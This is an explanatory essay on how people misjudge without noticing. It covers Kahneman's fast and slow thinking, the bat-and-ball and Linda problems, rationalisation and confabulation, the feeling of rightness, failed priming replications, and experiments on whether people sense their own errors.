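# Why people do not notice their own biased judgements: fast thinking, slow thinking and after-the-fact reasons

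## What does it mean to misjudge without noticing?

People often reach a wrong answer quickly, feel sure of it, and then explain it with reasons that played no part in reaching it. The best-known account of this pattern comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his research with Amos Tversky on judgement and choice. Kahneman distinguished fast thinking from slow thinking, and argued that fast thinking produces many of these errors and that slow thinking could correct them but mostly does not.

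The standard illustration is the first question of a three-question test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

The number that comes to mind is 10 cents, since $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat, which costs a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. Frederick points out that a bat at $1.00 and a ball at 10 cents differ by only 90 cents, while the problem requires a difference of a dollar. The correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the two together cost $1.10. Finding the mistake takes no algebra, because adding a dollar to ten cents is enough to show that the bat alone would use up the whole $1.10.

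A woman who answers 10 cents and moves on has not noticed that her answer is wrong. She may also be wrong about how she got it. If asked, she might say that she worked the sum through, and believe this, when the number simply came to her. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, she might know that she guessed and still be certain that she guessed right.

### Bias and heuristics

A bias is an error that goes in the same direction across many judgements or many people. If four people answer the puzzle with 10 cents and one gives the correct answer, 5 cents, their average is 9 cents. That is 4 cents too high, and asking more people of the same sort would not bring it down. If the five had instead answered 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 cents, four would still be wrong, but their errors would be random and would cancel out, leaving an average of 5 cents. So a single mistake is not enough to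 identify a bias.

Many biases come from heuristics, mental short cuts that answer a question without considering everything relevant to it. Kahneman gives an example from his own thinking in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He had long had the impression that adultery is more common among politicians than among doctors or lawyers, and had even found explanations, such as the aphrodisiac effect of power and the temptations of life away from home. Eventually he realised that journalists are much more likely to report a politician's affair than a doctor's, and that this alone might account for his impression. He had judged how common affairs were by how easily he could recall them, and so had answered an easier question than the one he was asking.

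The short cut usually works well, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes cases easy to recall, as the choices of newspaper editors did here. Kahneman's explanations, power and absence from home, might be good reasons why politicians have more affairs, if they do, but they were not why he believed that they do.

### System 1 and System 2

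*Of 2 Minds*, the first chapter of Kahneman's book, reprinted in *Scientific American*, defines the two kinds of thinking. System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control. Examples are knowing that 2 + 2 is 4 and hearing hostility in a voice. System 2 is slow thinking, or deliberation, which takes effort and attention. Most people can work out that 17 × 24 is 408, but they have to hold partial results in mind, and they could not safely do it while turning left across heavy traffic.

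The idea of two kinds of thinking is ancient. In the psychology of reasoning, it goes back to Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans, who suggested in 1975 that people largely make up their reasons for an answer after they have it. Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, credited the labels "System 1" and "System 2" to a 2000 paper by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, though Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, trace them to work by Stanovich from 1999. Kahneman's 2011 book introduced the labels to the general public.

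By then both Evans and Stanovich had given up the labels "System 1" and "System 2". They argue that "System 1" suggests a single system, when there are many different automatic processes, and they prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They also define the difference more narrowly than Kahneman does. In their account, the defining features of slow thinking are that it relies heavily on working memory, the small mental store that holds information while people use it, and that it lets people reason about hypothetical situations. Such thinking is usually slow, but slowness is not part of the definition. They also consider it a fallacy that bias always comes from fast thinking and correct answers always come from slow thinking.

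Their account of how the two kinds of thinking combine is otherwise close to Kahneman's. Fast thinking supplies an answer by default, and slow thinking may then intervene. Evans named theories of this type default-interventionist. In a rival theory, which Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both kinds of thinking run side by side from the start and compete. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person may never have checked 10 cents against anything on the default view, whereas on Sloman's view they were doing some reasoning about the sum from the start.

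Kahneman did not think that System 1 and System 2 exist as parts of the brain. He called them "fictitious characters" and defended them, under the heading "Useful fictions", because readers follow a story about agents more easily than a list of properties. He admitted that his colleagues regard such language as a sin, because it seems to explain a person's thoughts by the thoughts of little people inside the head. He replied that a sentence like "System 2 calculates products" is only a description, shorthand for the fact that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and interferes with driving. Saying that System 2 let the answer "10 cents" through therefore means that the person could have checked it and did not, but does not explain why.

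### Rationalisation and its neighbours

The idea of after-the-fact reasons has a separate origin in psychoanalysis. In April 1908 Ernest Jones, a young British doctor and follower of Sigmund Freud, read a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg. Freud wrote in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929) that the paper had given the field "a valuable concept and an indispensable term".

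In *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, Jones (1913) argued that people feel they must give a connected and logical account of themselves. When an act might look irrational, they supply "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". Jones describes a man who grows up among Baptists and dislikes the thought of believing something merely because his friends do. The man makes a great show of examining the evidence impartially, becomes a Baptist, and is offended if anyone suggests that his father's faith influenced him. Jones adds that the same arguments have no effect on a man from a Catholic home.

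The example depends on that comparison, in which the arguments stay the same but the belief changes with the upbringing. Jones offers it as an illustration and has no data behind it. It also doesn't show that the arguments had no effect, since by his account a Baptist childhood works by making Baptist arguments seem more sensible.

Jones thought the hidden cause was usually a feeling that the person could not accept. Later psychologists kept the idea that people explain themselves falsely but dropped much of the theory around it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalisation as the reverse of rational action. Someone who rationalises starts from what he has done and constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, whereas a rational agent uses his beliefs and desires to work out what to do. For example, a man who shoots another might conclude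 from this that the other threatened his life. People can also do this with a judgement, reaching the answer first and constructing the reasons for it afterwards.

Rationalisation means explaining a judgement or act with reasons that did not produce it, and usually believing those reasons. For example, Anna, a manager, interviews Tom and Priya for a post in accounts and chooses Tom because he was easy to talk to. When asked why, she says that he has more experience of audits. If she believes this, but would have chosen him even if he had had Priya's CV, she is rationalising.

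If Anna knows that his charm decided it, and mentions audits because that will look better in the file, she is lying. In practice, there are cases between lying and misjudging without noticing. Jones at first used "rationalisation" for explanations that people form mainly for other people, and "evasions" for the private ones. He then conceded that no sharp line divides them and that one word would do for both. Cushman finds it easy to see why people want to look better to others, as when someone claims to have eaten the last cookie to spare everyone else the awkwardness. He is puzzled by cases in which people come to believe their own story.

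Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own mind or past, whether or not it makes one look reasonable. A rationalisation that Anna believes is therefore also a confabulation. But if she says, sincerely and wrongly, that she chose Tom because he reminded her of her brother, she has confabulated without justifying her choice.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach, and it can happen before the decision. Perhaps Anna wants Tom from the first handshake, and only then reads the two CVs, excusing a gap in his and dwelling on a gap in Priya's. In that case, the audits really do affect her choice. Sandis (2015) argues that people in her position often correctly name the consideration they acted on, but have little idea why it counted as a reason for them. Anna may be right that she chose on audit experience and still not know that she would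 have cared less about audits if Priya had been the one with the experience. In Sandis's view, psychologists who treat every such answer as confabulation confuse what she acted on with what made her act on it.

Finally, an explanation given after the fact can still be true. Kahneman retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire commander who shouted at his men to leave a burning house without knowing why. Moments later the floor collapsed. He realised only afterwards that the fire had been oddly quiet and his ears unusually hot, because the centre of the fire was in the basement beneath them. He put his reasons into words after the act, but if the story is right, they were what made him act. Anna, likewise, might have taken in Tom's audit work at a glance and put it into words only a week later. An observer can't tell from a reason's timing or plausibility whether it is the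 real one.

### The explanation as five claims

The accounts of quick errors and invented reasons together form one explanation of how people misjudge without noticing. This explanation consists of five claims, and each needs its own evidence because any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. A fast process gives a wrong answer that feels right. To test this, researchers have to catch the answer as it first arrives, for instance by allowing only a few seconds, and ask people how sure they are. They also have to show that the tempting answer, and not the arithmetic, causes the trouble. Frederick supplies a useful twin of the bat-and-ball problem: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is identical (37 − 13 = 24, and half of that is 12 cents for the bagel), but no answer leaps to mind. A stopwatch alone will not do, if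 Evans and Stanovich are right that speed does not define fast thinking. A better test has people keep a string of digits in mind while they answer, which should hamper slow thinking and leave fast thinking largely alone.

2. Slow thinking usually lets it through. Kahneman infers this from the error itself: anyone who says 10 cents "did not actively check whether the answer was correct". The inference is too quick. A person who misreads the problem as saying that the bat costs a dollar will get 10 cents for the ball, and a check against the misreading will confirm it. The claim needs people who understood the question and could do the sum, and who nevertheless kept their first answer when they had time to change it.

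3. When slow thinking does engage, it often defends the answer. "The conclusion comes first and the arguments follow", as Kahneman puts it. Here the evidence has to come from what people do with extra time, and in particular from how often they abandon a wrong answer compared with how often they merely find more to say for it. People who were right from the start also produce arguments for their answer, so a fair test must include them.

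4. The person takes the reasons so produced for the real causes. An investigator can show this only by knowing the causes better than the person does, and the surest way is to control them. One could show many managers the same two interviews, swap the CVs for a random half of the managers, see whether their choices follow the CV or the candidate, and then ask each manager why. Such an experiment reveals what moved managers as a group and cannot convict Anna in particular. It must also rule out polite lies, and after Sandis it must make clear whether "why" asks for the consideration or for the cause.

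5. Intelligence and education do not prevent this. The claim has a weak reading, that some clever and well-taught people still go wrong, and a strong one, that they go wrong as much as anybody else. A few examples establish the weak reading. The strong one requires measuring ability and error in the same people and finding little or no relation between them. For education the comparison is harder, because people who choose to study statistics may have differed from others beforehand, so the best evidence would come from assigning training at random. Training might also teach people to get the sum right and leave them no better at knowing why they chose Tom.

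## How does a quick wrong answer come to feel right?

Kahneman's explanation begins with accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. In his Nobel lecture, he illustrates it with toy blocks. People who look at a tower of blocks see at once how tall it is, but have to calculate how much of the table the blocks would cover if laid flat. When the same blocks are laid flat, people see the area at once but have to calculate how tall a tower they would make. In both cases people have the information for both answers, but only one answer comes without effort.

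People also form more abstract impressions without trying, such as whether a thing is good or bad, whether it is surprising, and how closely it resembles something they know. But they usually have to work out how likely a thing is, and by then they already have an impression of resemblance.

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people often answer a hard question with the answer to an easier one, without noticing the swap. They called this attribute substitution. Anna, the manager choosing between two candidates, has to judge how well Tom would do the accounts. She already knows how much she enjoyed talking to him, and she may base her answer on that instead.

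Kahneman cites a survey by Fritz Strack and colleagues that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were barely related (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman infers that the dating question brought up a feeling about romance, which students then reported as their happiness. But the correlations would look much the same if students had actually judged their happiness and given too much weight to what they had just been thinking about.

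He regards an experiment that he and Tversky published in 1973 as more direct evidence. Their sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., described him as orderly, a rather dull writer and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The psychology students had good reason to rely on the sizes of the fields, since Kahneman and Tversky had told them that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful value. But their average rankings correlated almost perfectly with the resemblance rankings (0.98) and negatively with the estimated sizes of the fields (−0.63).

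### The Linda problem

The best-known case of substitution is about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave this description to 142 undergraduates and asked which of two statements was more probable:

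- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Most of these students (85%) chose the second statement. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true, P(A and B), is never higher than the probability that the first is true, P(A).

Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description, that 50 of them are bank tellers, and that 40 of those 50 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 50 in 1,000, or 5%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which here is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The second factor, the share of bank tellers who are feminists, can't exceed 1, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. If all 50 tellers were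 feminists, the two would be equally likely.

Resemblance does not follow this rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 other students to rank eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. Most (85%) ranked her as more like an active feminist than a feminist bank teller, and more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That order makes sense for resemblance, because being a feminist gives the bank teller something in common with Linda. But it also rules out every bank teller who is not a feminist. An added detail can therefore make a description more like Linda but less likely to be true of her, and anyone who judges likelihood by resemblance will get the order wrong.

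The researchers had two further reasons to think that people were judging probability by resemblance. When others ranked the eight statements by probability, their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the resemblance ranks. When the researchers dropped the sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

However, a match between two groups' averages does not show how any one person reached their answer. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman allow that some people may deliberately use resemblance to estimate probability. Others may know the difference between the two and still let their judgement of one influence their judgement of the other. Only people who fail to see the difference fit the later definition of attribute substitution, which requires that the person does not notice the substitution.

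Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to see the rule once the two statements appeared side by side. When people didn't, the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to help them see it.

| Task | People | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements by probability | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements by probability | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
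| Pick the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

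The error became less common as the researchers made the rule easier to see, but it did not disappear. Haste does not fully explain it. Another 58 students read two arguments. One was that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them, and the other was that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Even after reading both, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

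### Why a good story feels certain

The Linda experiments do more to explain which answer comes to mind than why people trust it. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask how sure people were. In interviews afterwards, most of those without statistical training did not try to defend their choice, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Kahneman attributes the feeling of certainty to what he and Carey Morewedge called associative coherence in a 2010 paper on associative processes in judgement. One idea brings up related ideas, which bring up others, until they form a single interpretation in which everything fits. Kahneman gives an example from vision, a figure that people read as the letter B between letters and as the number 13 between numbers. People who see only one of the two rows don't notice that the figure is ambiguous. He argues that quick judgement also leaves people unaware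 of the alternatives, and that doubt requires slow thinking because it involves holding two incompatible thoughts about the same thing.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman writes that people build a story from whatever information they have and make little allowance for what is missing. He calls this "what you see is all there is". If he is right, people's confidence should depend on how well the known facts fit together and hardly at all on how many there are. A few facts may even produce more confidence than many, since they are easier to fit into one story.

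Kahneman first saw this in himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped to assess candidates for officer training. In one test, eight strangers with their badges of rank removed had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt that they had seen each man's real character. Every few months they learned how their earlier candidates were doing at the officers' school, and each time their forecasts had been little better than guesses. The next day they watched a new group at the wall and felt just as sure.

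Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, which is confidence in a prediction that persists even when the person knows such predictions are poor. The assessors had vivid and consistent evidence about an hour at a wall, but almost none about how a man would lead soldiers in combat. In a 2004 lecture, which the Association for Psychological Science reported in *What Was I Thinking?*, Kahneman said that one reason bad results do so little to reduce confidence is that people whose prediction fails tend to remain convinced that what they predicted almost happened.

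The army story is a recollection, but Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) ran an experiment that varied the evidence people saw, reported in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. They wrote summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to staff on a drugstore's shop floor, the manager called the police and had him handcuffed for trespassing, and he sued the drugstore. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, and others read the background and both sides' arguments. All of them then predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and the researchers repeatedly reminded students who had read only one side that the jurors knew more than they did.

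Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide among students who had read one side and 11.1 among those who had read both, so the students who had seen fewer arguments were more confident. Their accuracy did not justify this extra confidence, since students who had read both sides predicted more accurately than the plaintiff-only readers and about as accurately as the defendant-only readers.

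The difference in confidence is less than one vote in 20, but it was almost the same size when Brenner and colleagues had actors deliver the arguments on video. They reconcile it with an older finding by Stuart Oskamp, whose participants grew more confident as they read more about a case, although their accuracy hardly changed. Oskamp's extra material generally agreed with what people had already read, whereas an opposing lawyer's arguments conflict with what people have already heard and make the story less coherent.

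In a final experiment, half the students had to rate the probable strength of the missing side's arguments before predicting the vote. This cut the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read. The other students had apparently just not thought about the opposing case, rather than dismissing it. When asked, 60% also said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, as a careful person would be, but people in the earlier experiments had been less confident after seeing both.

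Weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, a pattern that Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow call the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011). A $250 tax credit for buyers of hybrid and electric cars should make it slightly more likely that these cars will become common. Yet people who hear about a weak measure like this can rate that outcome as less likely than people who hear nothing. One explanation is that they judge by the tax credit alone and overlook the other reasons people might buy the cars.

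### The feeling of rightness

An answer can also feel right because it came easily. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and Morewedge and Kahneman listed it beside associative coherence and attribute substitution as a source of bias. Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, developed the idea into a theory of when people think again. In a 2010 talk, *Instinct vs Reason*, she proposed that people who reach a quick answer also make a second judgement, about the answer itself, and she named this the feeling of rightness. When the feeling is strong, the person sees no need to think further.

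Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested this in 2011 with the two-response method. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. They spent little time on first answers that felt right and rarely changed them, but thought longer about those that felt doubtful and changed them more often. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson and colleagues (2013) also linked the feeling of rightness to ease, finding that it was stronger when the first answer came faster.

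*Meta-Reasoning*, a review by Ackerman and Thompson (2017), reports that quick answers feel right whether or not they are accurate. Speed is often a fair guide to accuracy, because people are quick at what they know well. But in a puzzle like the bat and ball, a wrong number comes to mind at once, so it feels right and people see less reason to check it.

Most of this evidence is correlational. An easy problem might make an answer both fast and confident without the speed causing the confidence. Some researchers have therefore controlled the speed by showing people an anagram and then a proposed solution after a shorter or longer delay. Ackerman and Thompson take such experiments as evidence that speed affects how confident people feel.

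A coherent story may feel right partly because it is easier to take in. *Is it all about the feeling?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Sascha Topolinski and colleagues recorded the activity of people's facial muscles as they read sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden link, such as "dew", "comb" and "bee", which all go with "honey". While people read linked words, the muscle used in smiling became more active and the muscle used in frowning relaxed. Topolinski and Fritz Strack proposed that unexpected ease gives a brief, faint pleasure, which people then use in their judgement. But Brenner and colleagues did not measure how easily their students took in the arguments, so the idea that ease made those who read only one side more confident remains a guess.

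### Are these answers really errors?

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many of these answers are not mistakes. On one long-standing view, probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases, so it does not apply to a single person like Linda. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean plausible or well supported by the evidence. A student who has just read a paragraph about Linda's politics might reasonably think the question is about that paragraph. Gigerenzer adds that people do much better when they are asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each option, and he infers that the fault lies in how psychologists word the problem.

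Each of these points has a reply. Whatever "probability" means, anyone who wins a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller would also win a bet that she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a task that did not use the word "probability". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The extra green makes the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, but it also makes the sequence less likely to turn up. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

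Misreading does not explain doctors' answers either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. On average, 91% of the rankings placed a rare symptom together with a common one above the rare symptom alone. When the researchers asked, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis with no other symptoms, a reading that would have made their answers consistent.

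Gigerenzer is right about the effect of frequencies, which Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported in 1983. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is an error because that group is part of the first. Only 25% made the error when asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who think of 100 individual men can see that one group includes the other.

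These results are evidence against the idea that people don't know the rule, and they limit what anyone can conclude from the 85% who get the Linda problem wrong. The researchers designed their problems to produce errors, and say the results don't show how common such errors are in general. But the substitution explanation can hold even when people know the rule, because it requires only that an easier answer comes to mind first and that nothing in the question reminds them of the rule. Most students also still made the error when the question used percentages, which are a kind of frequency.

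In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a collaborator of Gigerenzer's, published joint experiments on the dispute, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the error. The error disappeared when they also dropped the unrelated statements from the list and replaced "bank tellers and feminists", which some people might read as everyone in either group, with clearer wording such as "feminist bank tellers". Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what this meant. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the wrong answers about Linda, but it can't easily explain the wrong answers about the die or those the doctors gave.

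### What depends on priming

A more damaging objection concerns priming, in which encountering one thing affects how a person responds to the next. In the form Kahneman made famous, a cue that people hardly notice changes what they do. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after rearranging sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Kahneman devoted much of a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to such studies and told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

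In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with more people, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and only those experimenters found it. Other researchers failed to reproduce several more of the studies in Kahneman's chapter.

Kahneman conceded the point in 2017, in reply to a critique by Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues. "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies", he wrote, meaning studies with too few participants to give reliable results. He said he should have known better, since his first paper with Tversky was about researchers who trust small samples too much. He still thought cues can affect actions, but accepted that the evidence was much weaker than he had believed.

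Kahneman's claim that unnoticed cues regularly influence what people do is the most weakened part of his account. His evidence that people judge things good or bad automatically has also weakened. In his Nobel lecture, he called another of Bargh's experiments "remarkable". In it, people were quicker to pull a lever towards themselves for pleasant words and to push it away for unpleasant ones, although the words' meaning was irrelevant to the task. Mark Rotteveel and colleagues repeated the lever task in 2015 and did not find the effect.

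Associative coherence also depends on priming, since Morewedge and Kahneman drew on priming research to describe how it works. But it needs only the kind in which reading "doctor" makes people faster to recognise "nurse", which is a much more modest effect than making people walk more slowly down a corridor. Psychologists have reproduced the word-recognition effect many times.

The evidence for attribute substitution, one-sided confidence and the feeling of rightness does not involve hidden cues. People read descriptions of Linda and Tom W. that the researchers had openly asked them to judge. Brenner's students knew they had seen half a case, and Thompson's participants rated a feeling they were aware of having.

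## Do people sense that a quick answer is wrong?

A feeling of rightness can be strong or weak, so a person might give a wrong answer and still have some doubt about it. Under the standard model of fast and slow thinking, which Kahneman shares with Evans and Stanovich, such doubt should be rare. In this model, slow thinking can correct a quick answer, but people usually don't check because it takes effort. A woman who says the ball costs 10 cents without checking has worked out nothing that could conflict with her answer, so she should be as sure of it as she is of an easy sum.

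According to *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), the model also implies that people who get the problem right typically think of the tempting answer first and then correct it. Researchers who recorded a first and a final answer would then find people who were wrong both times and people who were wrong and then right, but hardly anyone who was right from the start. The prediction applies only to problems with a tempting wrong answer, since adults can see at once that, for example, 9 is more than 1.

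Older studies fit the model without really testing it. People who solve such problems take longer on average than people who get them wrong, and people make more errors when they have only a few seconds to answer. But Bago and De Neys point out that someone who solves a problem slowly may have used the right method from the start and never thought of the tempting answer. Frederick inferred from what people said and scribbled in the margins that those who solved his problems had often considered the wrong answer first, but he did not report how many.

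### Doubts about wrong answers

Psychologists look for doubt by comparing a problem that has a tempting wrong answer with a control problem in which the tempting answer is right. In 2013, Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé did this with the bat-and-ball problem. In their control problem, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so subtraction gives the correct price for the banana, 90 cents. Students rated their confidence after each problem.

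About a fifth of the students solved the standard problem, and nearly all solved the control. Those who answered 10 cents to the standard problem were less sure of that answer than of their answer to the control. This is hard to reconcile with attribute substitution, which requires that people do not notice the swap. If they had taken "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" to mean "the bat costs $1.00" without noticing, the two problems would have looked alike to them, and they should have been equally sure of both answers.

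But the students may have been unsure about something other than the answer. The standard problem contains a more complicated sentence than the control, and a student could find that sentence awkward without suspecting that 10 cents was wrong.

Other ways of looking for doubt have given mixed results. In 2016, Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney tracked people's mouse cursors as they answered multiple-choice problems like the bat and ball. People who chose the correct answer tended to move towards the tempting one first, but those who chose the tempting answer showed no sign of being drawn to the correct one. In 2017, André Mata and colleagues tracked people's eyes and found that those who gave wrong answers paid less attention to the conflict in a problem than those who gave right ones. They were also worse at telling problems with a conflict from problems without one.

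De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, treats these two studies as exceptions. He says most experiments find that people who give the tempting answer are slower or less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Psychologists call this conflict detection.

### First answers and second thoughts

If people rate their confidence after thinking for as long as they like, we can't tell from the rating whether any doubt came with the answer or afterwards. To study the feeling of rightness, Thompson and colleagues used the two-response method, in which people give a quick first answer and then take as long as they like over a final one. But the participants were only told to answer quickly, so some may have thought the problem through before giving their first answer.

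In four experiments, Bago and De Neys made it harder for people to deliberate before answering. In one, they only asked people to answer at once. In the others, they set a strict deadline, had people hold something in memory while they answered, or did both. Some problems were about logic and others about proportions. In one proportion problem, 1,000 people attend an event, of whom five are professional boxers and the rest are IT technicians. Participants had to say whether an attendee who is strong is more likely to be a boxer or a technician.

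"Boxer" comes to mind first, but there are 199 technicians for every boxer. If all 5 boxers and one in ten of the 995 technicians are strong, there are about 100 strong technicians, and the chance that the person is a boxer is about 5%. "Boxer" would be the better guess only if fewer than 5 of the technicians were strong.

Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence. The results hardly changed when people had a deadline, a memory task or both. If those first answers had depended on slow thinking, fewer should have been correct when time and attention were limited. In 2019, they also reported that many of the people who solved the bat-and-ball problem after reflection had already solved it under pressure.

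De Neys concedes that a deadline cannot prove that people did no slow thinking, because no theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as slow. But constraints on slow thinking have a fairly small effect. He cites a large 2020 study by Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, in which such constraints reduced accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used the method on a different kind of mistake. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. The researchers gave 100 Americans 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained such a wrong name or word. One option was always that the question could not be answered as worded. Before each question, people memorised the positions of four crosses in a grid,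 and they had five seconds to give their first answer. Then they saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

On the sound questions, 89% of first answers were correct, so people were not simply guessing. Answers to the trick questions fell into four groups.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 62.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 16.7% |
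| Right | Right | 19.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.2% |

On average, in 46% of cases where people's final answer was correct, their first answer was already correct. This contradicts the idea that people avoid the illusion only by correcting themselves. But the results support another part of the standard model, that people usually keep a wrong first answer. Nearly 80% of first answers were wrong, and people corrected only about one in five of these when they had unlimited time.

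Beucler and colleagues then made the conditions harder for another 100 people, with a four-second deadline and a more complicated pattern to memorise. The share of trick questions that people got right the first time fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, while the share they eventually got right barely changed (35.9% and 34.4%). So some of the quick correct answers in the first experiment may have involved a little slow thinking.

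The researchers also asked people how confident they were in their first answers. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 90% for correct answers to sound questions and 72% for wrong answers to trick questions. People gave both kinds of answer within seconds while holding a pattern in memory, so the doubt must have come early.

However, much of this doubt came from people who went on to change their answer. Those who kept a wrong answer had been only slightly less confident in it than people were in correct answers to sound questions, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had answered "Don't know". People also doubted their mistakes less on the questions that fooled the most people.

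### What the doubt is about

De Neys has argued that people who give a biased answer also have a faint intuition of the logically correct one, and that the clash between the two makes them less confident. Kosourikhina and Handley tested this in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025), using arguments that people tend to misjudge.

One such argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would show that humans are flowers, since they need water too. If people sense the logic of an argument, they should feel a conflict over the roses, where the conclusion is believable but the reasoning is bad, and none over the humans, where the conclusion is unbelievable and the reasoning is also bad.

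Kosourikhina and Handley expected the opposite, because many people find this form of argument convincing when they have no opinion about its conclusion. In their first experiment, students had seven seconds to judge arguments built from nonsense words, such as "If a reptile is a yesp, then it is a saig". They accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a second experiment with different students, the figures were 63% and 62%. People who mistakenly think the argument about humans is a good one will feel a clash when they reach its absurd conclusion, but the argument about roses will seem entirely fine to them.

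In the first experiment, 94 students judged 64 arguments with ordinary words and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With valid arguments, they showed the usual pattern of being less confident when logic and belief conflicted (69) than when the two agreed (76). With invalid arguments, they were more confident when logic and belief conflicted (72) than when the two agreed (66). Students who wrongly accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion were about 10 points more confident than students who rightly rejected one with an unbelievable conclusion, so their doubts would not have helped them find these mistakes.

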